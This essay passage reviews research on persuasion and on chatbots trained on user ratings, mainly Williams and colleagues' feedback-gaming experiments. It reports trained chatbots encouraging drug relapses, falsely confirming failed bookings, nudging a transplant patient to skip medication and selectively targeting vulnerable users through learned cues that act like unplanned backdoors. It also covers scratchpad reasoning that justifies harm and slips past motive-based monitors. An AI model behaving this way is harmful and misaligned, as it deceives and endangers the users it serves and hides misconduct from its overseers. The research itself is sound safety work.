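A good teacher differs from a manipulator largely in the means they use. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, a process that manipulation bypasses. Dynamic Reward MDPs cannot directly express this distinction. A reward function in the model can judge actions and their results but not the change from one cognitive state to another, so it can't account for a person's wish not to be frightened into a new opinion. Another example from the Dynamic Reward MDP paper shows the gap. A man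 who drinks too little water always falls one unit short of his target, and the AI can raise the target by making him anxious about dehydration. ParetoUD accepts a moderate dose of anxiety here, since every version of him prefers the result. The researchers mark this outcome as hard to assess.

One practical test is whether the influence still works once the person knows about it. In *Just the Facts* (2026), conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and the reduction held up when the researchers disclosed that the AI was trying to persuade. The effect shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without factual evidence and arguments. Disclosure weakened political persuasion in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), where some users were shown a card stating the chatbot's persuasive aim and exact instructions before the chat.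 The card reduced persuasion on all 60 UK policy issues in the study, by an estimated 2 points or more on each.

So some of the political effect depended on users not knowing what the chatbot was for. The test is imperfect, because a chatbot that is open about its purpose can still give false reasons, and a user who has seen the card may discount good ones. But a developer could run it to look for a difference that wouldn't show up in Bob's numbers alone.

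### Can training find this kind of influence?

Some early evidence comes from recommender systems. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose preferences changed in response to what they saw. Before deploying a recommender, they estimated how it would shift those preferences, then trained recommenders with a penalty for unwanted shifts. The penalised systems stayed significantly closer to the shifts the researchers had defined as safe. Ordinary training had therefore moved the users' preferences further than it needed to, although the researchers had programmed how these users responded.

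A chatbot can also change people a great deal over time without planning beyond its next reply. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who is unsure whether vaccines are safe and starts at 50%. In the simulation they are safe. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, usually the one she currently leans towards.
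2. The chatbot privately sees two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial reply picks at random and reports honestly. A sycophantic reply makes whichever claim best supports the opinion she just voiced, true or not.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to learn from evidence, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

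Each claim raises or lowers her odds by a factor of 1.5. Twelve more claims for the false view than for the true one are therefore enough to move her from 50% to over 99% confidence that vaccines are dangerous. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, spirals almost never happened. When every reply was sycophantic, each user became certain of whichever opinion she had voiced first, so half of them spiralled. Even one sycophantic reply in ten raised the rate significantly.

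Each of the simulated chatbot's replies supports what the user said in that round, and her next message reflects the belief that the reply just strengthened. The chatbot isn't trying to convince her of anything, and its horizon is only one step, but it still influences her by Carroll and colleagues' definition.

Banning false claims reduced the spirals but did not end them. When the chatbot chooses between two true pieces of evidence, at least one will favour the false view 64% of the time, so it can often support the user's mistake without lying. Warning the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped only partly. The model leaves out one important protection, because its user learns about vaccines only from the chatbot, while real people also hear from friends, doctors and newspapers.

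### How far do real people move?

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that closely parallel the conspiracy example. In the first experiment, 1,092 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the researchers told the model to argue for it, and fell by 12.1 points when they told the model to argue against it.

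The ratings are more worrying for anyone who trains on user feedback. People who talked to the model that promoted the conspiracy rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 out of 5, against 3.84 for the debunking model). They also found it more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more. Bob's example depends on the convert giving better ratings, and here real people did so after one conversation. Costello and colleagues suggest this happened because participants had picked theories they already half believed, so the debunking model had to challenge their judgement while the other model affirmed it. They didn't train a model on these ratings, but a developer who did would be rewarding it for promoting conspiracies over debunking them.

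A second conversation, in which the AI corrected its false claims, easily undid the effect and left belief 5.8 points below where it had started. In a later experiment with the standard GPT-4o, instructing the model to use only accurate arguments reduced the rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6.

AI is now better at this than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and human experts argue for policy positions in text chats that typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. Compared with a control conversation, the AI also increased donations to Save the Children by 21.3 pence per person out of a £1 bonus, while canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for years increased them by 6.6 pence.

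The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Listeners could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. False claims were as closely linked as true ones to listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot, and users would probably give a thumbs-up to a conversation that made them feel that way.

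Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a Dynamic Reward MDP, influence that wears off earns the AI less reward, unless it can keep renewing that influence without giving up much reward elsewhere. A chatbot that someone uses every day has many chances to renew it.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested roughly this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, it quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, which moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved attitudes by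 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) goes further and argues that the persuasive power seen in studies has not carried over to the real world at all.

This is good evidence against slow, hidden steering of political opinions. It is weaker evidence about chatbots trained on user feedback, because the covert chatbot always argued against what people already thought, while training on ratings would tend to favour agreeing with them. The simulated vaccine sceptic and the people who half believed a conspiracy theory moved in the direction they already leaned. An eight-week experiment with a chatbot that agrees with its users would be a closer test.

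## What did language models learn from simulated user ratings?

The theory so far describes behaviour that would earn good ratings, but a chatbot might never produce it during training. For instance, a chatbot that always refuses to encourage drug use never gets the high ratings that some users would give to encouragement. To test this, Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. The chatbots learned to support drug relapses, invent bookings, nudge undecided people towards risky choices and agree with extreme political views.

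The simulated users' wishes stayed fixed throughout, so these experiments don't test whether models shift users' preferences. This is partly why the researchers chose the term "feedback gaming". They would reserve "feedback tampering" for deeper, more lasting manipulation, such as changing a user's values.

### The training loop

The main experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chatbot that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful replies. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 130,000 opening situations, and no training run used the same one twice. Each round of training had four steps:

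1. The chatbot talks to simulated users, giving one or two replies per conversation.
2. A second language model rates each reply from 1 to 10, as the user would.
3. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations become good examples, and the lowest-rated sixteenth become bad ones.
4. KTO, the method for learning from unpaired ratings, makes the good replies more probable and the bad ones less so.

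The updated chatbot then talks to new users, and the cycle repeats until the ratings stop rising.

In step 2, the researchers didn't ask the rater model for a single number. They took the probability p(k) that it gave to each score k, and averaged:

rating = 1 · p(1) + 2 · p(2) + … + 10 · p(10)

Each rating was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the rater model assigned to each. For example, a 60% probability of an 8 and a 40% probability of a 3 produced a rating of 6. For conversations with two replies, the researchers averaged the two ratings. They calculated ratings this way because language models were very bad at following instructions to give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only occasionally.

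Step 3 ranks conversations against each other, so the top ten out of 160 become good examples even if the users disliked all 160. In the first round, these may contain ordinary replies that are slightly more indulgent than the rest. Training makes such replies more common, so the next ten come from a more indulgent batch. A chatbot can move from refusal to encouragement this way without anyone showing it a harmful reply.

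Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as it continued. The speed surprised the researchers because their training method, KTO, finds new behaviour only through random variation in the chatbot's replies, and the best-rated behaviour often went directly against its safety training. In preliminary experiments, they also tried a method that imitated the best conversations and ignored the worst. It gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably, so the effect isn't limited to KTO.

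### Ratings before and after training

| Setting | What the simulated user likes | Average rating before | Average rating after | What the chatbot learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful habit | 4.30 | 8.61 | To encourage the habit and leave out its dangers |
| Booking assistance | Hearing of no errors | 2.91 | 8.28 | To hide failed bookings |
| Action advice | Replies that suit their mood, which is good after a risky choice | 8.35 | 9.50 | To nudge undecided users towards the risk |
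| Political questions | Agreement with their ideology | 6.76 | 9.62 | To agree, even with extreme views |

These numbers measure the simulated users' satisfaction. To measure harm, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, score the conversations in three of the settings. For action advice, they counted how often the simulated user went through with the risky choice. The original chatbot rarely behaved badly, except in some of its action advice, but training sharply increased problematic behaviour in all four settings.

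GPT-4o-mini was not a fully reliable judge. On milder topics, such as overeating and overspending, it rated encouraging the behavior as harmful only when its input also included a note describing the user as gullible. Without such notes, its harm scores for these topics are probably too low.

### Therapy and politics

Each therapy user struggled with one of twelve problems, including anger, gambling and theft, and the chatbot could read notes about their history. In one example, a chef who had promised to stay clean after an overdose wanted to take heroin before a food critic's visit. The trained chatbot called this a great idea. In another, a pharmacist with a gambling addiction considered selling medicine from work. The chatbot praised the plan and told her how to hide it.

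The researchers wrote these tastes into the rater model's instructions. In the overspending conversations, for example, they specified that the user wanted the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. They also specified that therapy users hate replies that refuse to engage or feel scripted, and a safety-trained chatbot's refusals can come across that way. Encouragement was therefore bound to get the best ratings. The therapy results show that safety training didn't stop the chatbot from learning what the ratings rewarded, but they can't show how many real users would give such ratings. Williams and colleagues expect many people in therapy-like conversations to prefer difficult truths.

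The researchers reply that a small minority is enough. When only 2% of the simulated users wanted validation, the chatbot still learned to encourage those users while behaving properly with the others. The researchers also expect some real feedback of this kind because of the hidden actions and delayed consequences discussed earlier, because people like having their views confirmed, and because a few may deliberately give misleading feedback to teach the chatbot bad behaviour.

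The simulated users who wanted validation gave good ratings only when the chatbot approved of their bad habit. Some real users would probably reward that approval too, but their ratings may be less consistent. For example, someone who wants permission to drink one day may be grateful for a refusal the next. Inconsistent ratings would give training a weaker signal, and the experiments don't show how weak the signal could get before the chatbot stopped learning to encourage the habit.

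The simulated ratings are easier to defend in the political setting. The users there were liberals, conservatives, socialists and members of the alt-right, and the rater model had information that they preferred replies in line with their ideology. Real people showed a similar preference in Costello and colleagues' experiment, where they gave better ratings to the AI that supported a conspiracy theory they partly believed.

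The users' questions looked neutral, but their wording revealed the user's opinion, and the chatbot learned to detect it. When one user asked whether political change sometimes requires violence, the trained chatbot agreed enthusiastically and praised Stalin for crushing his opponents. But Williams and colleagues considered the replies especially problematic for only one of the four groups, so much of what the chatbot learned was probably milder flattery.

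### Three ways to hide a failed booking

In the booking setting, a customer wants a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or tickets to an event. The chatbot tries to book it with a software tool, and the tool returns an error that the customer can't see. The researchers told the rater model that the user doesn't like errors, so honest reports of a failure tended to get poor ratings. This resembles Lang and colleagues' example of the hidden error message, but with a language model that can also make false statements. The chatbot learned three main ways to avoid the bad rating:

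- **Claiming success.** A couple wanted a table at a rooftop restaurant for their anniversary. The restaurant's reservation system was down, but the chatbot told them that it had booked the table for Friday at 7:30 pm.
- **Discouraging the booking.** The chatbot might ask whether the customer really wants to go to New York in this weather. Some of the simulated customers had already mentioned a small worry, such as the monkeys at temples in Bali, which the chatbot could build on.
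- **Carrying on as if nothing had failed.** The chatbot ignores the error and asks for more details, as though it had not yet tried to book.

All three are deceptive, since they leave the customer unaware of the failure. Discouraging the customer is also manipulation, because the chatbot hides why it has started to raise doubts. This second strategy became more prominent when the researchers filtered lies out of the training data.

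The researchers had told the chatbot not to give any ticket details without a successful booking call, and the error messages often included a similar warning, so its false confirmations broke explicit rules. But the researchers had also made deception easier to learn by telling the chatbot that users can't see error messages and won't know about an error unless it mentions one. A developer might leave out that hint, and the chatbot would then have to discover through trial and error that users can't see the errors. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the project, Carroll argues that developers can't really hide such a common weakness from a model, since it will learn about it from the feedback.

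The booking tool also fails every time, which is unrealistic. The researchers acknowledge this but say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible settings, not to measure how often it would occur in real products. Occasional failures could still discourage honesty. Suppose the tool fails in 16 of 160 conversations and the chatbot reports every failure. The other 144 customers get their bookings and are mostly pleased, so the ten lowest-rated conversations will probably all be honest error reports. Training then makes such reports less likely. If the chatbot ever claims success after a failure, the customer can't tell and is likely to rate the false confirmation as highly as a real one.

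The short conversations are a bigger departure from reality. They end after two replies, long before the couple arrives at the restaurant, so any later rating from an angry customer has no weight. As in the backup example, this gives lying its largest advantage. Williams and colleagues expect real users to discover the false bookings eventually, but that would discourage lying only if users' complaints counted against the original reply.

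In Kongsilp's 2026 test, simulated customers thanked an agent for failures they couldn't see, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to this training method.

### Advice that gets its reward later

The action-advice users are undecided about whether to do something, such as try online bingo, take up smoking or skip their medication. After the chatbot's first reply, GPT-4o-mini estimates how likely the user is to go ahead, and the simulation uses that probability to choose at random whether they do. Users who go ahead report that they enjoyed it, and their good mood can raise the rating of the chatbot's next reply.

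If the conversation is among the highest-rated, both replies become examples to imitate, so training rewards the first reply for the user's good mood after the decision. The chatbot learned to leave out the negative consequences of risky choices, and users made such choices much more often. In one conversation, an organ transplant patient was tired of the side effects of an anti-rejection drug. The chatbot suggested that missing one dose probably wouldn't matter much. The patient skipped it and said it felt amazing, and the chatbot congratulated them.

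Williams and colleagues admit that it is somewhat unrealistic for harmful choices to consistently lead to better feedback, but argue that a chatbot might learn to recognise the users who are likely to enjoy a risky choice in the short term, and encourage only them. This would depend on how predictable users' experiences are and how much the chatbot knows about them.

The assumption is more believable for some choices than for others. Skipping a drug with unpleasant side effects may well feel good that day and cause harm later. But someone who loses money on their first bet may blame the chatbot that encouraged it. Action advice is therefore the weakest of the four settings for predicting what a chatbot would learn from real feedback. The setting still shows that training can reward a chatbot for getting a user to do something outside the conversation, when the result makes the user happier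 with its later replies.

These conversations have an optimisation horizon of only two replies. In exploratory experiments, Williams and colleagues trained chatbots with horizons of up to 10 steps and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with horizons of one or two steps, although Bob's case might suggest that longer conversations would teach more manipulation.

This is weak evidence against the theory, because training became unstable at these lengths and the researchers concluded that their method wasn't good enough for long horizons. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods improve. That may be right for users like Bob, but a longer horizon could also discourage some of the behaviour seen here. As in the clickbait example, the user's later disappointment could then count, in this case when the customer discovers that the table doesn't exist.

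### Other settings and other models

Some of this behaviour carried over to settings the chatbot had not been trained on. A chatbot trained only on action advice also lied consistently about failed bookings. Booking customers gave it an average rating of 7.68, compared with 2.91 for the original model and 8.28 for the chatbot trained on bookings. A chatbot trained only on therapy users who wanted validation got 9.56 from the political users, almost as high as the chatbot trained on political questions.

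Learning to please users dishonestly in one setting did not always make a chatbot better at it in another. Training on bookings lowered ratings among therapy users who wanted validation from 4.30 to 3.87, and training on political questions barely changed them. The chatbot trained on political questions also did slightly worse than the original with booking customers.

Higher ratings in a new setting don't necessarily mean more harm. The researchers also tested the chatbots on therapy users who wanted help resisting their bad habits. These users rated the action-advice chatbot slightly higher than the original model, at 7.14 out of 10 against 6.79. The chatbot trained only on users who wanted validation averaged just 1.42, because it had learned to encourage harmful habits and kept doing so with people who wanted to resist them.

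Williams and colleagues repeated the main experiments with three of Google's Gemma-2 models, which have 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Problematic behaviour increased significantly in these as well. The researchers spent less effort adjusting the training settings for Gemma, so they consider these results a lower bound on how harmful the models could become.

The results therefore hold for more than one model, and still appear at 27 billion parameters. Their implications for the much more capable models of 2026 are less clear. A better model might learn faster what its raters reward. But it might also have stronger safety training, which could make the first slightly harmful replies too rare for training on ratings to reinforce.

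### Reasoning that justifies the reward

The researchers also asked some of the trained chatbots to write out their reasoning in a private scratchpad before answering. They looked most closely at a therapy chatbot for which 10% of the training users wanted validation, so they could give it two versions of a user that differed only in character traits.

One of these users was Pedro, a restaurant owner with a methamphetamine addiction who was exhausted and afraid of losing his job. In the first version, the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, a trait typical of the users who had rewarded validation. The chatbot wrote that its duty as a therapist was to help Pedro feel worthy and hopeful, and that the drug was key to that. It planned to avoid mentioning the negative consequences, then told him to take a small hit. In the second version, the notes described him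 as open to other ways of managing stress. The chatbot planned to remind him of the dangers and suggested exercise or meditation.

The researchers call the first kind of reasoning "RL-induced motivated reasoning", where RL stands for reinforcement learning. The term comes from psychology, where motivated reasoning means building an elaborate case for something one already wants to do or believe. After training, the chatbot's written reasoning consistently justified whatever had earned high ratings, nearly always by appealing to the user's good. It often included plans to manipulate or deceive the user for their supposed benefit. Openly harmful motives, such as keeping control over a user's life, were rare.

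To see how far this would go, the researchers wrote notes saying that a user had always opposed methamphetamine and that thousands of doctors were certain he would die painfully if he took it. When he asked whether he should take it, the chatbot usually concluded that the doctors were wrong. In one answer, it misread the notes and wrote that he would die if he *didn't* take the drug. Only one of 20 answers advised against taking the drug, and this was the only case in the analysis where writing out its reasoning led the chatbot to drop a harmful recommendation.

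The booking chatbot's reasoning changed in a similar way. Before training, it included a plan to apologise for a failed flight search, but after training it noted the error and concluded that mentioning it would not be helpful.

None of the training included a scratchpad, so the ratings never rewarded the reasoning directly. Williams and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have absorbed the justifications it gives to users and reused them in its private text. They also consider out-of-context reasoning, in which a model can describe a pattern that its training data contained but never stated. In some answers, the chatbot did refer to the user's dependence on its advice when explaining its plan, and this trait was associated with high ratings for validation.

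### Did the chatbot intend to manipulate?

A language model's written plan to hide a drug's dangers is weaker evidence of intent than it appears. Other researchers had already found that a model's reasoning text doesn't always reflect the process that produces its answer, and several features of this experiment make the text harder to trust.

The chatbot's first explanations were shallow and vague, so the researchers told it to keep asking itself why it had its goals until it reached the "root" of its motivation, and then to question that too. A model that follows these instructions will produce deep-sounding motives whether or not they influenced its answer. In Pedro's case, one stated motive was to keep him coming back to therapy. This motive can't have come from the ratings, because the therapy training consisted of single replies and never rewarded return visits.

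The scratchpad reasoning was supposed to explain the chatbot's behaviour, but using a scratchpad also changed that behaviour somewhat. Without one, the trained booking chatbot typically pretended that the tool had worked and made up details. It no longer invented information when it had a scratchpad, although it still didn't mention the error.

Asking the chatbot directly didn't settle the question either. The researchers asked the therapy chatbot whether recommending drug use is ever excusable, and it said no. In another test, they posed as an outside observer and pointed out that it gave other users the opposite advice. It tended either to refuse to continue or to "admit" that it tailored its answers to the user's traits. The admission described the pattern correctly, but it could be another after-the-fact justification.

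The evidence fits at least two explanations. The chatbot may represent that certain users reward validation and choose its replies to exploit this. Or it may have learned only to encourage users with certain traits, and to write a plausible rationale when someone asks for one. For a stronger test, researchers could change the plan in the scratchpad and check whether the reply changes too. They could also tell the chatbot that a dependent user gives high ratings for honesty, and check whether it stops encouraging the habit.

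The uncertainty about intent matters when trying to detect manipulation from a model's reasoning. In their summary of the work, Williams and colleagues suggest a model that always justifies harmful behaviour as beneficial might be more dangerous than one that openly acknowledges harmful intent. A monitor that looks for hostile motives would have missed most of these cases, because the chatbot usually wrote that it was trying to help.

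## Can a model single out the users who are easiest to sway?

Most people who tell a chatbot about a gambling problem probably want help to stop, and they would rate encouragement to gamble poorly. If the chatbot had to give everyone the same reply, their ratings would outweigh those of the few who like encouragement, and training would favour honest advice. But a language model's reply depends on its whole prompt, including the user's wording and any stored notes. The model can therefore learn to give most people honest advice and encourage only the few who rate encouragement well, which gets better ratings overall than treating everyone alike.

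Williams and colleagues call these few users "gameable", meaning that an AI can get positive feedback from them by harmful means. To test whether a model would learn to single them out during training, the researchers mixed them with ordinary users in different proportions.

### Harm aimed at one user in fifty

The mixed populations came from the therapy setting. Gameable users wanted approval for a harmful habit, and the others wanted help resisting it. The chatbot could read notes implying that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on it, and that the others made their own decisions. Nobody told the chatbot how these traits related to the ratings.

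Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while behaving appropriately with the vast majority. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the gameable share shrank. One likely reason is that training only needs enough examples of gameable users, however small their share. A product with a million rated conversations a day would collect 20,000 from a 2% minority.

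A short description of the user could reverse a chatbot's advice. In one check, a trained chatbot with no notes about the user was asked whether the user should try methamphetamine for the first time, and it strongly advised against it. The researchers then added two lines saying that the user depended too much on the chatbot and tended to treat its words as absolute truth. With those lines added, the chatbot recommended the drug and called its risks myths.

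### What gives a gameable user away?

"Gullible" is close in meaning to "gameable", so these notes may have made the chatbot's task too easy. Williams and colleagues therefore tried other cues, this time with equal numbers of gameable and ordinary users.

| Difference between the two groups | What happened in training |
| --- | --- |
| No notes, but fairly clear differences in the opening message | The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than with the gullibility notes |
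| No notes, and openings that are hard to tell apart | It struggled with one reply per conversation but had no trouble with two |
| Notes that differ only in favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest | It learned faster than with the gullibility notes |
| No difference at all in the openings | 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others turned harmful |

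In the first variant, an ordinary smoker might say that being a good father means quitting for good, while a gameable one asks whether a few cigarettes would be so terrible. In the second variant, both kinds of user make excuses. For example, a gambler who asks whether his lottery system is worth a try is gameable, but one who asks what harm another game could do is not. A human reader would also find it hard to guess which of the two is gameable.

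The favourite-colour result is the most striking, because liking red has nothing to do with being easy to sway. Any feature can serve as a cue if it reliably accompanies good ratings for harmful replies. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have slowed training by making the chatbot more careful with such users.

When the openings were identical, the chatbot could tell users apart only by their replies during the conversation. It often got this wrong, and a fifth of its conversations with ordinary users turned harmful. The 75% figure for gameable users is probably an underestimate, since the researchers estimate that the model scoring harm could reach only about 85% without notes about the user.

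These simulated users may also have made their wishes unusually obvious. For longer conversations, the researchers told them to press the chatbot for decisive answers and avoid compromises. A real person who wants permission to gamble may not make that clear in their second message.

### How sure does the chatbot need to be?

An invented example shows when targeting pays. Suppose that indulging a gameable user raises the rating by 2 points compared with honest advice, and indulging anyone else lowers it by 4. If p is the probability that this user is gameable, the average gain from indulging them is

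2p − 4(1 − p) = 6p − 4

This is positive only if p is above two-thirds. Below that, honest advice earns the better rating on average.

When 2% of users are gameable, the odds that a random user is gameable are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. A probability of two-thirds means odds of 2 to 1. By Bayes' rule, a cue multiplies the odds by how many times more common it is among gameable users than among others, so the cue must be

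2 ÷ (1/49) = 98

times as common among gameable users for the chatbot to break even. If half of all gameable users show the cue, no more than about one in 200 other users can show it.

The required ratio falls quickly as gameable users become more common. The cue must be 18 times as common among them as among other users if they make up 10% of the population, but only twice as common if they make up half. The ratio also depends on the ratings. If indulging a gameable user gained 4 points and indulging anyone else lost 5, the cue would need to be about 61 times as common among gameable users when they make up 2% of the population.

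The gullibility notes easily met this standard, because the researchers wrote them for gameable users only. The conversations with identical openings would not have met it. In those, the chatbot was 3.75 times as likely to turn harmful with a gameable user as with anyone else (75% versus 20%). That is enough in an evenly split population, where 79% of the users it indulged were gameable. If the same rates held with only 2% gameable users, about 7% of the users it indulged would be gameable, and the poor ratings from everyone else would discourage it from indulging anyone on such weak evidence. Williams and colleagues also expect these rates to change with the mix of users.

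The experiments therefore show that a chatbot can target a small minority of users identified by a very clear cue, or a large group identified by a weak one. They leave open whether it can target a small minority identified by a weak cue, which may be the more common situation in a real product.

The same calculation helps explain why annotator feedback is harder to game in this way. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so p stays at the base rate. If 2% of annotators liked indulgent answers, a model that gave them to everyone would lose 3.88 points on average. Training on annotator feedback can still reward tricks that work on most people, such as hiding an error. The researchers point out that the main exception is when annotators write the prompts and talk to the model themselves, since their messages give it information about them.

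### What memory and longer conversations add

Few single remarks are 98 times as common among gameable users, but several weaker cues can add up. Suppose that over a month a user asks for reassurance before every decision, says that nobody else understands them, and thanks the chatbot only when it agrees. If each of these habits is five times as common among gameable users, and they occur independently within each group, together they multiply the odds by

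5 × 5 × 5 = 125

This is more than the 98 required. The true figure would be lower because the cues would overlap, since someone who constantly wants reassurance is also likely to thank the chatbot for agreeing. But a chatbot that remembers past conversations can combine remarks that would mean little on their own.

Longer conversations also let a chatbot test its user. In the invented example, suppose the chatbot mildly approves of a bad idea once, which loses it half a point with ordinary users and reveals exactly who is gameable. The average loss across all users is about 0.49 points. Afterwards, the chatbot can indulge the gameable 2%, which gains an average of 0.04 points per user in each conversation, so it recovers the loss after 13 more conversations.

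Current training methods may not reward such a test, because they would have to credit a reply for gains made in later conversations. But a chatbot can benefit without planning a test. If it happens to approve of a bad idea and its memory records that the user was delighted, it can use that information in later replies, even if training only looks at one conversation at a time.

### Why do average scores miss it?

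In the invented example, perfect targeting raises the average rating by only 0.04 points, because nothing changes for 98% of users. A developer who monitors average satisfaction would hardly notice the increase. A standard benchmark may reveal even less, since it typically gives every model the same prompts without any user's notes or history. If no prompt contains the cue, the targeted behaviour never appears.

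Williams and colleagues ran their trained chatbots through three public tests:

- **Sycophantic answers.** The chatbot answers 1,070 quiz questions, with and without a hint of what the user believes, and the test measures how much the hint changes its accuracy.
- **Sycophantic feedback.** It comments on 210 arguments, poems and maths solutions. The test checks whether its comments become more positive when the user claims to like the work or to have written it.
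- **Toxicity.** It completes 400 unfinished sentences, 25 times each, and the test measures how often at least one completion is toxic.

The test scores often barely changed, even for chatbots trained only on gameable users. The therapy chatbot trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference from the original model. The tests miss the harm for two reasons. They include no gameable users, and they measure different behaviour, since a quiz question can't show whether a chatbot would encourage a relapse.

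Adding the cue to every test prompt works only if the tester knows what the cue is. A tester might reasonably guess "depends on the chatbot's guidance", but few would think to try "likes red". The researchers recommend inspecting flagged conversations from the training data, where the cue must appear. Outside evaluators usually don't have those conversations, so the developer would have to inspect them.

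Standard tests missed a similar problem in an experiment that involved no user ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to imitate warmer versions of existing replies. The training raised the error rate on questions with checkable answers by an average of 7.43 percentage points, and by 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Yet the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests, apart from one small model whose knowledge score fell.

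As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on colder versions of the same replies, and those models did not show the same consistent loss of accuracy. So the problem came from the warm style, not from the additional training. The models weren't seeking good ratings from sad users, so their extra errors with those users don't amount to deliberate targeting. But a developer who relied on the standard tests would still have missed those errors.

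### A backdoor that nobody planted

A backdoor in a language model is behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue. An attacker might add examples to the training data so that the model writes unsafe code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. Without the phrase, the model behaves normally and passes its tests.

Williams and colleagues argue that their targeted chatbots had learned something very similar to a backdoor, although nobody intended it. The favourite-colour version is nearly a textbook example, with red as the trigger. The behaviour came from ordinary training on ratings from different kinds of people, which is also how a chatbot learns to explain things simply to beginners. The researchers conclude that personalisation gone wrong can look just like a backdoor.

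The trigger for a planted backdoor can be a string of characters that almost no ordinary user would type, but in the therapy setting it was a description of the people most likely to follow bad advice. The harmful behaviour would therefore appear for those users.

The researchers also suggest that users could create such backdoors themselves, intentionally or not. Someone who keeps rewarding a chatbot for approving of their drinking could train it to do so whenever it is given their profile. The researchers trained one shared model for all users in their experiments, and they expect the problem to be worse if developers train a separate version for each user.

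### Do current models notice vulnerability?

A chatbot that learns to target easily swayed users has to infer something about them and act on it. Recent studies offer evidence that models can do both, though mostly from models that followed instructions or had already finished training.

Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked models to describe what a user was looking for. On personal questions, such as whether the user had behaved badly in a quarrel, the most common two-word phrase in the descriptions was "seeking validation". The researchers then found patterns in the models' internal activity that corresponded to such assumptions about the user. Strengthening the patterns for seeking validation or emotional support made replies more validating, and weakening them made replies less validating.

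This is better evidence than a model's own explanation of its behaviour, because the researchers changed the internal activity and saw the replies change. They caution that the patterns might capture related features of language rather than an assumption about the user. The models' guesses also seem to match what people want from each other more than what they want from an AI. When messages sought validation indirectly, people expected emotional support or reassurance 94% of the time from a human but 58% of the time from an AI. A model that assumes people want the same response from it as from a human would indulge many who wanted a straight answer.

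Cheng and colleagues also examined eight very long conversations with six people who had suffered severe psychological harm during delusional spirals. As the conversations went on, GPT-4o and Gemini gave higher scores to assumptions such as the user wanting emotional support and companionship. Llama-70B's scores fell, possibly because it handles long texts less well. Memory could preserve this kind of accumulating evidence, but the researchers elicited the scores afterwards, and six people is a very small sample.

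A model can infer that a user wants validation without providing it, because how it acts on that inference depends on its training. In *Social Priors* (2026), a deliberately antisocial version of a model was more likely than the other versions to assume that users were seeking validation, but it was no more sycophantic. It described one user as trying to gain "emotional leverage".

Models often agree more with users when they have stored information about them. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports more agreement when models had a memory profile of the user, though not in Llama 4 Scout, and user contexts did not raise agreement in GPT 5.1. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that placing a matching profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across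 14 models. These findings don't show that models single out vulnerable users.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, where they gave models the goal of persuading simulated people, with or without a description of those people's weaknesses. Even when the goal was ethically neutral, seeing the description raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's use of manipulative emotional appeals from 1.29 to 1.77 on a scale from 0 to 2. GPT-4o adjusted its tactics to the person, and in the unethical tasks it used these appeals much more with emotionally sensitive people than with resilient ones.

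Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer-service assistants. In one case, an airline customer who was very short of money asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. When the assistant had no other goal, it recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When the company gave it hidden instructions to promote the voucher, it used the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the worse offer.

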